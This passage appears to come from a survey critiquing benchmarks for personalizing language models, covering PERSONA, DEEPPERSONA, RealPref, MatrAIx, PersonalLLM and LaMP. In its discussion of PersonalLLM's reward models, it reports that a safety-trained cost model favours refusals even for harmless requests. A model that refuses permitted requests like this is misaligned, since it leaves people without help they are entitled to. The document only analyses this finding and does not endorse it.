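PERSONA reports a kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 between GPT-4 and the participants, which is substantial agreement. This means that people and GPT-4 interpret a description in similar ways. Given a profile of a liberal, retired gardener, both draw on similar ideas about what such people like, and some of those ideas may be stereotypes. The study did not have real people, such as an actual retired manager from the Philippines, answer as themselves. To test how faithfully GPT-4 plays a real person, the researchers would have had to describe each participant, have GPT-4 play that description,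 and compare its choices with the participant's own.

The paper is also inconsistent about how well GPT-4 did. The text first reports high agreement, then says that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more than GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B did, and that the latter two were less accurate. A figure caption lists Llama 3 among the models with the highest agreement, but also groups it with GPT-4 among those with widely spread opinions and "relatively low accuracy". The version Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) published at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, makes no substantive changes and keeps these statements. These inconsistencies matter because GPT-4 wrote both responses in every pair and served as the judge.

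SynthLabs' *Synthetic-Personas*, the description published with the public data, claims more than the study supports. It says the paper showed a strong correlation between the dataset and real human preferences, and expresses the hope that the data can act as a surrogate for some of the more controversial ones. But the study's participants, like the crowdworkers in Personalized Soups, did not report their own preferences. The paper's limitations section, by contrast, warns that the feedback may not perfectly mimic real preferences and that synthetic personas can perpetuate stereotypes.

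### What a score of 5% implies

PERSONA Bench, the benchmark built on this dataset, tests new responses. A model answers a question, and a model judge that has the persona's profile passes the answer if it needs no further revision to suit the persona.

Models given no information about the persona passed only about 5% of the time, almost regardless of their size or general ability. This is partly a virtue in a personalization benchmark, because a high score requires information about the user.

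But the same number implies that an ordinary good answer is wrong for almost everyone. In the utility formula, this means that shared quality hardly counts and nearly every persona needs something different on nearly every question. Real people's preferences seem to diverge less, since most of the examples that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied showed no diverging preferences. The comparison is loose, because the measures differ and Castricato and colleagues chose questions that divide people. Still, the low score may be due as much to the judge as to the users. A model asked whether an answer needs revision can usually find something to revise. And if the judge works from the same instructions as the rewriter, an answer could fail just for being long.

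Most of the other tests gave the tested model the same profile as the judge. These tests measure how well a model adapts an answer to a description, not whether it can learn a person's preferences from their choices. The best method had the model summarise the relevant parts of the profile before answering. The paper contradicts itself on whether reasoning step by step helps. According to the text, it lowered scores, often badly, but according to a caption, it beat answering directly.

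Castricato and colleagues also let models try up to 16 times and counted a success if any attempt passed. Llama 3 70B overtook all the OpenAI models on this measure, but the measure favors models with more varied output. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, a method that knew nothing about the user would succeed within 16 attempts 56% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because real attempts at the same question aren't independent, but the measure still needs its own baseline.

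### How PERSONA compares with common practice

PERSONA is more careful about its population than most work of its kind. It names that population, the United States, and compares its personas with official statistics. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models, including PERSONA. Of these, 27 (43%) targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 22 (35%) explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative. Nearly half mentioned no demographic attributes in the main text.

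The review covers only major AI conferences and papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, so it may miss better or worse practice elsewhere. Batzner and colleagues separate whether the personas match a population from whether the experiment resembles real use, a distinction that applies directly to PERSONA. They judged that 38 of the studies (60%) relied on fully constructed interactions that were unlikely to reflect how people use language models. A common example is putting a list of demographic traits into the prompt, which real users rarely do.

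PERSONA matches its users' demographics to the census, but their preferences come from GPT-4. A sample can therefore have the right number of 73-year-olds and still misrepresent what they prefer.

### Would more attributes help?

One response has been to make personas larger and more numerous. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* contains 6 million synthetic Americans, aligned with official statistics. The company's wider collection has grown to about 53 million personas from seven countries, and *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how NVIDIA uses it to train its own models. Other projects have concentrated on detail, since a few hundred attributes might leave GPT-4 less to guess than 33 do.

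In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generate profiles with about 200 attributes each. They collected the attributes from conversations between users and chatbots and arranged them in a tree with 8,496 nodes. To create a persona, they draw basic facts such as age, occupation and location from tables rather than from a language model, because models tend to fall back on majority-culture defaults. A model then infers the persona's core values from those facts, expands the values into an attitude to life, invents up to three formative events and derives hobbies from them.

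A model guesses each persona's values from demographics, and much of the rest of the profile depends on that guess. Two people of the same age, job and city may disagree completely about family duty, but the model cannot determine from the basic facts which one it is describing. Wang and colleagues take steps against stereotypes and include some attributes that have little to do with the core of the profile. This makes the personas more varied, but it adds no evidence about how values are distributed among people who share those basic facts.

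In their own tests, more detail seemed to help up to a point. Model judges scored personalized answers highest when profiles had 200 to 250 attributes, and lower at 300. However, one of the ten criteria was how many profile attributes an answer used, which favours methods that supply many.

They also compared simulated answers to six questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, with real national results. For the United States, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.331 with the detailed personas, 0.365 with those of an earlier method and 0.580 when the model received only a simple cultural prompt. Zero would be a perfect match, so the detailed personas are better but still far off. Even a perfect match would show only that the right proportion of simulated Americans gave each answer, and each individual persona could still hold the wrong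 opinion.

A benchmark can also specify users' preferences directly, so that nobody has to infer them from attributes. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents *RealPref*, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 gives each of 100 synthetic users ten preferences and an event that explains each one. Emma, for instance, prefers herbal tea to sugary soda because soda left her sluggish at a beauty workshop. The benchmark places these preferences in long conversations, sometimes only as hints, and tests whether a model follows them later. Models did worse as conversations grew longer and hints became less direct.

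It hardly matters for that purpose whether Emma is realistic, because her preference is in the conversation and the test measures whether the model uses it. Guo and colleagues therefore call RealPref a controlled diagnostic test and not a complete simulation of user behaviour.

The assumption returns in the part of the test that covers "generalized" preferences. GPT-4.1 infers three further preferences for each user from the original ones, for example that someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics also favours eco-friendly cleaning products. The benchmark treats these inferences as correct, though real people are often less consistent. Its 37 topics cover food, travel, work and similar matters, but there is no heading for politics, religion or ethics. One instruction specifies "value-free" preferences, meaning only that they shouldn't always be healthy or socially approved, so they can include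 a fondness for late-night fast food.

The largest project so far is Li, Hao and colleagues' *MatrAIx* (2026), with 8.3 billion records and a scheme of 1,290 attributes. The synthetic records come from a network of probabilities that keeps related attributes, such as age and education, plausible together. The project also released about a million records, of which 599,847 draw on real sources, including Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews, national survey responses and 1,487 PRISM profiles. These sourced records include only the attributes their sources support. This improves the descriptions, because many now start from evidence about an actual person, but the behaviour still comes from whichever model plays the persona.

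*MatrAIx* tests whether models act as their personas should. In 366 of 400 trials (91.5%), the persona showed the assigned behaviour or correctly avoided it. Nearly all of the ten behaviours were matters of style, such as emoji use, politeness, jargon, humour and the amount of commenting in code. Claude Opus 4.8 both played the personas and judged the results, just as a single model did both for the 96% in PERSONA. When GPT-5.6 played the personas instead, the success rate fell by about 12 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 was never long-winded when the persona called for it.

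In other results from the same project, the share of personas who chose a paid plan on one product page ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% depending on which of three models played them, even though the personas were identical. Across 88 recorded answers that could be compared between models, the median kappa was approximately zero, so two models playing the same persona typically agreed no more than chance would predict. If a persona's attributes determined its preferences, changing the model should have had a much smaller effect.

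In another experiment, personas asked a chatbot for a meal plan and reported how likely they were to follow it. In the runs with GPT-5.5, none of the links between that answer and 82 attributes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Attributes closely related to the question did affect responses. In a task with a finance tool, for example, personas assigned different levels of trust responded differently, and the trust groups fell in the same order with all three models. But an attribute that close to the outcome works much like an instruction, similar to telling a user in Personalized Soups to like short answers.

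Adding attributes can make a persona more varied and give the model more information, but someone or something still has to infer a choice from the description, so the assumption that a description determines a preference remains. *MatrAIx* acknowledges this by treating findings about people as hypotheses until humans confirm them. It also warns that a good result is ambiguous when the same model plays the user and powers the system being tested, because the model may favor its own output. PERSONA has this problem whenever GPT-4 judges an answer that GPT-4 wrote.

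*MatrAIx* also proposes a test of individual personas, which has not yet been run. A model would be given a persona built from the first half of a real conversation and asked to write the user's next messages, which would then be compared with what the person actually wrote. Repeating the test with someone else's persona, and with none, would show how much the description contributes to the match.

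## PersonalLLM: users made by mixing reward models

In Personalized Soups and PERSONA, each user starts as a written instruction or profile, which a language model then interprets. PersonalLLM, which Zollo and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, instead defines a user as a list of ten numbers, with no age, job or stated preference. Each number sets how much one of ten existing reward models contributes to the user's taste.

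PersonalLLM considers profiles built on race or gender reductive, and it avoids GPT-4 as a judge because that model is expensive, opaque and liable to change. The benchmark also needs many users because it is meant to test whether a method can use the histories of thousands of earlier users to serve a new one.

### Eight good answers to every prompt

The researchers pooled 37,919 prompts from public datasets, removed the very long ones and drew 10,402 at random. About 78% of these come from two collections of requests for help that Anthropic published. Eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each answered every prompt once, which gave 83,216 responses. The researchers set aside 1,000 prompts for testing.

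Ordinary preference data often pair a good response with a bad one, and nearly everyone picks the good one. PersonalLLM takes its responses from eight strong models. These responses should be similar in quality, so the choice among them should depend more on taste. In the paper's example, a user asks what to try in Italy, and the answers suggest pizza in Naples, shopping in Milan, the architecture of the Duomo and the history of the Colosseum.

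The sample record in the paper's appendix is less promising. The prompt asks for five words that rhyme with "cat", and all eight answers are short lists drawn mostly from the same few words. Two skip the introductory sentence, and one uses bullet points and bold type, so anyone who prefers one of these answers is probably choosing by format.

Zollo and colleagues wanted the responses to differ in political viewpoint and culture too, but their procedure doesn't ensure this, since each model gave its usual answer. The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that such answers cluster in a small part of the range of human values. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that different models answer open-ended prompts in very similar ways, with average similarity scores of 71% to 82%. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda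 and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same prompt will be somewhat alike, and that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Researchers therefore still disagree about how uniform the models are. But if all eight models advised against the wedding loan, no simulated user could show a belief in family duty by choosing among their answers.

### A user as a weighted sum

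Each of the ten reward models scored every response. User i's score for response y to prompt x is:

> Rⁱ(x, y) = Σ w_bⁱ · RM_b(x, y), summed over the reward models b = 1, …, 10

RM_b(x, y) is the score from reward model b, and w_bⁱ is the weight of that model for user i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The user prefers the response with the highest weighted total score.

A small example with two reward models and two responses shows how users come to disagree.

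| | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | 2 | B |
| User with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | A |
| User with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | B |

With these scores, a user prefers A whenever the weight on the first model is above one third. Suppose A is the kind answer about the wedding loan and B is the frank one. The formula doesn't show why the two users disagree, because the weights would be the same whether the first reward model gives extra points for length, warmth or advice that favours family.

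In terms of the utility formula, shared quality is whatever the ten models agree on. The noise term is zero because a user always gives the same pair the same scores. The circumstances term is also empty, since the only circumstances are those in the prompt, which is identical for every user. Style and values both affect the reward models' scores, but they aren't labeled separately.

The formula also limits what a user can want. If all ten reward models score A above B, every possible user prefers A, because no set of positive weights can reverse a ranking that all ten share. PersonalLLM therefore cannot produce a user with a conviction that none of the ten models rewards, however many users a researcher generates.

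The scale of each reward model's scores also matters. If the second reward model in the example gave scores ten times as large (10 for A and 20 for B), its ranking would stay the same, but the first user's totals would become 4.4 for A and 4.8 for B, so that user would now prefer B. The formula adds the weighted scores without normalizing them first, so a model with widely spread scores counts for more than its weight suggests.

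Each user's weights stay fixed across prompts, so a user can't give more weight to one reward model on questions about money and to another on questions about religion. The mix is still less rigid than the fixed instructions in Personalized Soups, because a reward model may score long answers higher for one kind of question and short answers higher for another. But every user with a high weight on that model gets the same pattern.

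### What α does

Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate positive numbers that add up to 1. A single parameter, α, controls how even the weights are. When α is very small, one reward model gets nearly all of a user's weight. When α is large, each model gets roughly a tenth of every user's weight, so the users are almost identical.

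PersonalLLM uses three small values of α. Under the distribution, a user's largest weight averages at least (α + 1) / (10α + 1).

| α | Average largest weight is at least | Resulting users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | Near-copies of the ten reward models |
| 0.05 | 70% | Mostly one model, with some influence from others |
| 0.1 | 55% | More blended, and more often in agreement |

PersonalLLM notes that users cluster very tightly around the ten reward models if α is too low, and it uses 0.05 for most of its analysis. Even at that value, the 1,000 users are more like variations on ten people than 1,000 unrelated people.

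Each reward model gets the same weight on average, so the choice of models determines the make-up of the population. Three of the ten come from the developer weqweasdas and three from OpenAssistant. Together these two developers supply 60% of the total weight, a share nobody chose to match how common any taste is among people.

### What the reward models disagree about

Most reward models predict what people in general will prefer, so when two of them disagree, they are giving different estimates of roughly the same thing. Their disagreement doesn't show that they represent different users. It may partly reflect differences between people, because developers trained the models on preference data from different groups of annotators, but nobody has shown that each model represents a recognisable group.

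One of the ten reward models had a different purpose. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model* describes it as trained on safety data to help make another model more harmless. On RewardBench, the public test Zollo and colleagues used to pick their reward models, it ranked the better response higher in nearly every case where a model should refuse, but in only 28.4% of the harmless cases where a model should answer. A simulated user weighted heavily toward it would tend to prefer refusals even to harmless requests. Dong and colleagues, who used eight reward models as users, found at least one that usually disagreed with the majority.

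Some of the disagreement may be error. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* compared several reward models with the labels in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The cost model matched about 45% of the labels and one of the OpenAssistant models about 59%, while guessing would match about 50%. The cost model's low figure partly reflects its different purpose. That explanation doesn't apply to the OpenAssistant model, and its departures from the usual label are hard to interpret as personal taste.

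PersonalLLM also uses reward models where they are probably least reliable. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and compared their average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The ratings and scores matched less closely when responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them, which are the conditions PersonalLLM tries to create. Part of the drop occurs because a narrower range of quality lowers any correlation. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that a reward model's preference between two good answers resembles any person's preference.

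Some evidence suggests that reward models differ in ways that look like values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The study used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten, Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, and Llama-based models words about individual achievement.

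PersonalLLM mixes reward models from both model families, so a user weighted towards Gemma might favour the family-minded answer about the wedding, which would be a difference in content as well as manner. But one-word answers may not predict preferences about something like advice on a loan. Christian and colleagues also trace the leaning to the underlying language models, before any training on human preferences, so this difference in values would not have come from any group of people.

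### More varied than prompted personas

Zollo and colleagues tested whether their simulated users disagree more than personas do. They had 1,000 simulated users choose among the eight responses to each test prompt, then had a reward model score the same responses for each persona in a sample from PersonaHub, a large collection of generated descriptions. The conference version of the paper lists 1,000 personas, and another version lists 500.

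| | PersonalLLM users | Prompted personas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which one response won a majority of users | About half | Nearly 90% |
| Prompts on which at least five of the eight responses were someone's favourite | About 60% | About 30% |

The personas also strongly favoured the same four of the eight language models, while the PersonalLLM users spread their choices more widely. On these measures, describing 1,000 different people to a model produced simulated users with very similar preferences.

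The comparison is weaker evidence about persona benchmarks in general, though. In PERSONA and Personalized Soups, GPT-4 plays the user or follows the user's instruction. PersonalLLM gave the persona to sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*, a reward model that outputs a score and cannot reason about a character first. This model is also one of the ten that make up PersonalLLM's users, so the test compares mixtures of ten reward models with one of those models given different persona descriptions.

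Reward models may be particularly bad at using a persona description. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tried to steer seven of them towards the views of particular groups by adding text to the prompt, and found no evidence that it worked. FsfairX was not among the seven, but the result suggests that some of the uniformity comes from using a reward model. A chat model playing the same personas might have produced more disagreement, or it might only have produced more elaborate stereotypes.

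More disagreement is also not necessarily better. If 1,000 users picked among eight responses at random, each response would get about an eighth of the votes and none would win a majority. This population would score better than PersonalLLM on both measures in the table, even though its users would have no preferences to learn. Determining the right amount of disagreement would require many people's choices among the same eight responses.

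### Looking for style in the choices

Random users would show no stable preferences, so the next analysis is more informative. For 1,000 users with α at 0.05, Zollo and colleagues took each user's most and least preferred responses to every test prompt. They fitted a logistic regression for each user to estimate how strongly each feature of a response is associated with being the preferred one.

One set of regressions used what the paper calls semantic features. Existing classifiers scored each response for formality, educational value and five emotional qualities: approval, caring, excitement, joy and optimism. The other set used syntactic features, such as counts of words, punctuation marks, list items, and adjectives and adverbs.

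Users tended to prefer responses with educational value and dislike very formal ones, but the strength of these preferences varied. They did not uniformly prefer longer responses or bulleted lists. If they had all preferred longer responses, a method could have raised its score by writing more, and the score would have had little to do with personalization.

The regressions therefore support the view that the users differ in style. They are weaker evidence about which style features matter, because several of the features are correlated. Longer responses have more punctuation and usually more list items, so the effects of length, punctuation and lists are hard to separate. The semantic and syntactic features were also in separate regressions, so an apparent dislike of formality could partly be a dislike of a syntactic feature that is correlated with it.

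These regressions also could not detect a difference in values, because none of the features records what a response recommends. If a user consistently favoured advice to help family, and the answers giving that advice also used caring language, the coefficients would show a preference for caring language. Ana and Ben, whose choices do not distinguish them, would get the same coefficients.

The simple features predicted the choices of the prompted personas more strongly than those of PersonalLLM's users. This is consistent with Zollo and colleagues' aim of creating users whose tastes go beyond simple attributes, but it could also happen if the reward models' scores contained more error. A better test would use the altered pairs from the wedding example, with the tones swapped or the overdue cards added. This is easy with simulated users, because the ten reward models can score as many new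 pairs as a researcher writes.

Users disagreed more when a prompt contained words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than when it began with "who", "when" or "where". A method tested on PersonalLLM therefore has to learn when to personalize as well as how, which is realistic.

### A score of 0.839 on opinion polls

The one comparison with real people uses OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. One question asks how worried people are about computer programs making hiring decisions, with four answers from "Very worried" to "Not at all worried". Zollo and colleagues had a population of simulated users answer the questions, then compared the spread of their answers with that of real respondents.

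The representativeness score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. On a four-point scale, the distance is largest when everyone would have to move from one end to the other. The score is 1 minus the distance divided by its maximum, averaged over questions, so a perfect match scores 1.

PersonalLLM's users scored 0.839 against the American population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also scored higher than those models for 59 of 60 demographic groups. The exception was people who had not finished high school, for whom OpenAI's small early model ada scored 0.835 and PersonalLLM's users scored 0.832.

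The number is less impressive than it looks, because random answers can also score highly. If real answers to a four-option question split 20%, 35%, 30% and 15%, a population that answered at random would split 25% each way and score 0.93. Spread-out answers tend to score well, which may be why ada beat OpenAI's far more capable text-davinci-003 for every group. The paper's scores also vary little by group, from 0.803 for Orthodox Christians to 0.841 for people who have never married. Republicans get 0.812 and Democrats 0.834, even though the two parties' supporters disagree about a great deal.

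As with DEEPPERSONA's survey comparison, even a perfect score would not show that any individual simulated user is realistic, because the measure compares the populations one question at a time. Suppose half of real people answer yes to two questions and the other half answer no to both. In the simulated population, half the users answer yes to the first and no to the second, and the other half do the reverse. Both questions split evenly in both populations, so the score is 1, but no simulated user has the same combination of answers as any real person. Personalization depends on such combinations because a method has to predict someone's next choice from their earlier ones.

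Elle adds a reason to doubt that mixing reward models produces users from different parts of society. The seven reward models in that study, apparently including three of PersonalLLM's ten, differed in how well they matched survey respondents overall. But the groups they matched better and worse were largely the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. If the reward models in a mix share the same leanings, changing their weights won't remove those leanings.

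### Learning from users who resemble one another

Zollo and colleagues also ran some first personalization experiments. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot, up to five examples of responses a user had liked or disliked, had it answer a new prompt, and scored the answer with that user's formula. Showing only liked responses worked best.

But the chatbot also improved when the researchers gave it the user's least preferred responses and labelled them as liked. PersonalLLM attributes this to all eight response models being stronger than Llama 3 8B, so that even a disliked answer is worth imitating. A method can thus raise its score by learning what makes answers good for users in general, even when the labels reverse the user's taste. The difference in scores between correct and false labels is better evidence of personalization than the improvement over having no examples.

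In the second experiment, the chatbot had only five unrelated choices from each new user. The researchers compared these with a database of 10,000 earlier users, found the 20 most similar users and took examples from their histories. The best version did slightly better than using the new user's own history.

The other benchmarks can't easily offer this part of PersonalLLM, and a company with millions of users faces much the same task. But mixing reward models to make users produces many similar ones. With ten reward models and 10,000 database users, about 1,000 users give any particular model the most weight. A real person with an unusual combination of tastes may not have nearly as many similar users to draw on.

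### What the ImageNet argument requires

Zollo and colleagues list the realism of their users among the benchmark's limitations. In its defence, they compare the benchmark to ImageNet, where progress on the artificial task of sorting dog breeds carried over to practical tasks.

This claim is about methods, and it requires only that a method that beats another on PersonalLLM usually beats it on real users too. That could hold even if every simulated user had tastes that no human shares, because some skills are useful with either kind of user, such as learning from five examples, ignoring an irrelevant history and noticing when a question has one right answer.

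ImageNet had the advantage, however, that its photographs showed real dogs and the breeds are real differences between them. A closer parallel to PersonalLLM would be a set of photographs labelled by a blend of ten older image classifiers. A new classifier could score well on it by learning the old ones' mistakes.

Some methods would also score higher or lower on PersonalLLM for reasons unrelated to real people. A method that treats each user as a weighted mix of a few shared tastes makes the right assumption, because that is how the users were made. A method that asks whether the borrower has other debts gains nothing, because the simulated user has no debts and no answer could change the ten weights. With real borrowers, the second method might well do better than the first. Dong and colleagues found that methods which differed clearly on PersonalLLM mostly performed about equally on summaries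 judged by people. This is one reason for caution, although those people also disagreed with one another less than PersonalLLM's users do.

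## LaMP: real authors whose past writing stands for their preferences

The users in *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) are real journalists, researchers, email senders, shoppers and film fans rather than synthetic personas. The benchmark uses existing records of what these people had written, cited, tagged or rated, and tests whether a language model can predict another entry. Salemi and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

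Nearly every label in LaMP is something a person did, which avoids the main problem with PERSONA, where GPT-4 checked its own work. But a record of what people did doesn't show which of two responses they would prefer, so LaMP has to assume that users want a model to write what they would have written themselves.

### Seven tasks

| Task | Source | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | A database of scientific papers | The title of an author's paper and two possible references | The reference the author cited |
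| Movie tagging | MovieLens, a film recommendation site | A description of a film | The user's tag, out of 15 |
| Product rating | Amazon | The text of a user's review | The user's rating, from 1 to 5 stars |
| News headlines | HuffPost | An article | The journalist's headline |
| Scholarly titles | The same database of papers | An abstract | The author's title |
| Email subjects | Avocado, a restricted research collection | An email | The sender's subject line |
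| Tweet paraphrasing | Sentiment140, a collection of tweets | A reworded tweet | The original tweet |

Each user's *profile* is a history, not a description. It usually lists past inputs and outputs, such as articles with their headlines or reviews with their star ratings. For the tweet task it contains only tweets, and for the citation task only the titles and abstracts of the user's own papers. Average profile size ranges from about 18 tweets to 287 news articles. Many of the users are unusually productive, because Salemi and colleagues kept only researchers with at least 50 papers and reviewers with at least 100 reviews.

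LaMP splits its data in two ways. The user-based split tests a model on users who don't appear in the training data. The time-based split uses the same users for training and testing, and the model has to predict their most recent items from older ones.

Citations and tags have a right answer, so the main measure for them is accuracy. For ratings, it is the average number of stars by which the prediction misses. The four writing tasks use ROUGE, which measures overlap with the text the person actually wrote. In its usual form, ROUGE-1 counts single words:

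> ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's text + words in the person's text)

Suppose a columnist's real headline is "Always lend money to family". If a model writes "Never lend money to family", its headline shares four of the five words and scores 0.8, despite giving the opposite advice. "Help relatives who need a loan" gives much the same advice but scores 0. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that metrics of this kind leave the user out of the evaluation, and call for better ones.

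### What the tasks can reveal about a user

The four writing tasks mainly reward style, because the input already supplies the content. The model never has to work out from someone's history which side they would take. If a columnist has argued for lending to relatives, the article contains the argument and the model only has to word the headline. Likewise, a reworded tweet still contains the opinion.

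Citations and tags depend more on interests and habits. In the citation task, the wrong candidate is usually a paper that a co-author has cited but the author has not, so the model has to distinguish the author's interests from a close colleague's. This difference in interests resembles a context difference, since a researcher who changed fields would cite other papers. Movie tags reflect what a person notices in a film and how they understand the tag.

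The rating task requires less knowledge of the user, because a review usually makes clear whether the reviewer liked the product. The profile can mostly help by showing how generous the reviewer is with stars. Values may affect a rating, for example if a reviewer marks products down for wasteful packaging, but the review would probably mention the packaging.

None of the seven tasks requires the model to give advice or take a position. The model could complete all of them for a user who believes strongly in family duty without needing to know about that belief.

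The assumption that users want what they would have written is reasonable for ghostwriting. A journalist who asks for a headline may well want one like her earlier headlines. The assumption works badly for questions, because someone who asks what sarcoidosis is wants an answer she could not have written herself. Even in ghostwriting, past work is an imperfect record of taste. Some people would like a model to write better than they do, and Salemi and colleagues note that journalists also have to represent the article faithfully and appeal to readers.

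In LaMP, as in PRISM, different users rarely have the same input, so it is hard to isolate personal taste. Films are the exception because many people can tag the same one.

### How much a user's history helps

A profile was often too long for the models of 2023, so Salemi and colleagues retrieved a few items from it and put them in the prompt. They tried ranking items by shared words, by similarity in meaning, and by how recent they were. The table gives results on the user-based split for FlanT5-base, a small model with 250 million parameters that they trained on each task. For the last column, they tuned the retrieval method and the number of items on separate data.

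| Task and measure | No example | Random item from any user | Random item from the same user | Selected items from the same user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.734 |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.556 |
| Ratings, average error (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.246 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.186 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.450 |
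| Email subjects, ROUGE-1 | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.587 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.528 |

The history helps on every task, but by very different amounts. Citation accuracy rises from barely above chance to 73.4%, while the tweet score rises by only 0.019. A second method, which processes 16 items separately before combining them, does even better on citations (75.4%) and tags (0.642).

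The movie result is less impressive when compared with a baseline in the paper's appendix. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, reached 60.9% accuracy on the same test with no information about the user, while FlanT5-base reached 55.6% with selected items in its prompt. Some of the apparent benefit of personalization on this task may therefore come from making up for the model's weak performance without it.

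Progress on headlines has been slow. In the time-based version, FlanT5-base reached a ROUGE score of 0.177 in 2023. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (Wang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.193 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.199 with a newer 9-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough, because the studies didn't all use the same test items. The low scores probably reflect the task as much as the models, since an article allows many good headlines and ROUGE rewards only the words of the one that appeared.

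### Emails, and the value of any example at all

The email task has the largest gain of the four writing tasks, and the two middle columns help explain why. The model scores 0.379 without an example and 0.473 with one random email from anybody's profile. The random email usually comes from someone other than the sender, so it can't reveal the sender's taste. This part of the gain must come from seeing what a subject line in the collection looks like.

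A random email by the actual sender raises the score only slightly more, to 0.486. Choosing the sender's most relevant emails raises it to 0.587. About 45% of the total gain of 0.208 comes from including any example, 6% from using the sender's own email instead, and 49% from choosing the most relevant ones among the sender's emails.

The gain from choosing an email by shared words rather than at random could reflect personal style, but a simpler explanation is that the search often finds another email from the same conversation, which may have nearly the same subject line. In the user-based split, the profile can include such emails because it contains the sender's other messages from any date. In the time-based split, the profile contains only older messages, and the training and validation emails that fall between them and the test email are left out. The gain is only 0.012 in the time-based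 split, compared with 0.100 in the user-based split. This pattern fits the simpler explanation, though Salemi and colleagues did not test it.

The scores for headline generation raise a similar doubt. One random headline by the same journalist helps barely more than one by someone else (0.162 against 0.159). A single headline may be too little to show a journalist's style, but most of the improvement comes from finding earlier articles that resemble the current one.

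However, similar items help more reliably when they come from the user's own history. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave FlanT5-base similar items from a random sample of all users' histories. This improved performance on movie tags and scholarly titles but lowered it on the other four tasks they tested. Similar items from the user's own history helped on almost all of the six tasks, so LaMP does contain some personal information.

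Wu and colleagues then tested which parts of the histories the model was using. Pairing past inputs with the wrong outputs, such as one article with another's headline, usually did little harm to performance. For headlines, titles and tags, showing only the user's past outputs worked about as well as showing complete pairs, or better, partly because more of them fitted into the prompt. Product ratings were the exception, because a star rating means little without its review.

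If a model does just as well without being given what each headline was for, it has probably learned what the user's headlines look like, not how the user's choices depend on the situation. This matters for a benchmark of preferences because a person may want detail on one topic and brevity on another, and a model can learn that only from responses paired with their topics.

Liu and colleagues include the missing comparison in their method. To measure the value of an item from a user's history, they replace it with another user's item that matches it in topic, length and relevance to the current request. They credit the item as personal only to the extent that it helps more than its replacement. This is a stricter control than a random email because it changes the person while keeping the subject matter roughly constant.

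### The disputed tweets

The tweet task is the only part of LaMP whose data includes model-generated text. Salemi and colleagues selected real tweets of at least ten words and used GPT-3.5's paraphrases of them as the inputs.

In *PRIME*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025) tested their personalization method on LaMP but left this task out because, they said, its "GPT-3.5–generated labels do not truly represent real user behavior". As worded, the objection confuses the input with the label. The label is the tweet that the person wrote, and only the input is artificial.

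A version of the objection still holds, because no user in the data asked for a GPT-3.5 paraphrase to be turned back into a tweet. A model can also do well by learning to reverse GPT-3.5's habits. If the paraphrases are usually more formal than the originals, making all of them more casual would raise the score for most users without distinguishing between them. The high score without any user history (0.509) shows how much the paraphrase and general training already provide. When Salemi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the larger FlanT5-XXL without training them on the task, adding the user's tweets slightly lowered both models' scores.

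Zhang and colleagues complain, more broadly and with better reason, that LaMP mainly tests surface-level personalization such as imitating a writing style. To capture users' beliefs as well, they built a separate test using data from an online debate forum. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) similarly describes LaMP as focused on imitating style and topic, and adds that the benchmark doesn't check whether outputs are factually correct.

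Both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also omitted the email task, because the data are not public. This is unfortunate, since Salemi and colleagues had included it because models were unlikely to have seen those emails in training. Models may have seen the public tweets, articles and reviews.

### Does a high score mean that the text sounds like its author?

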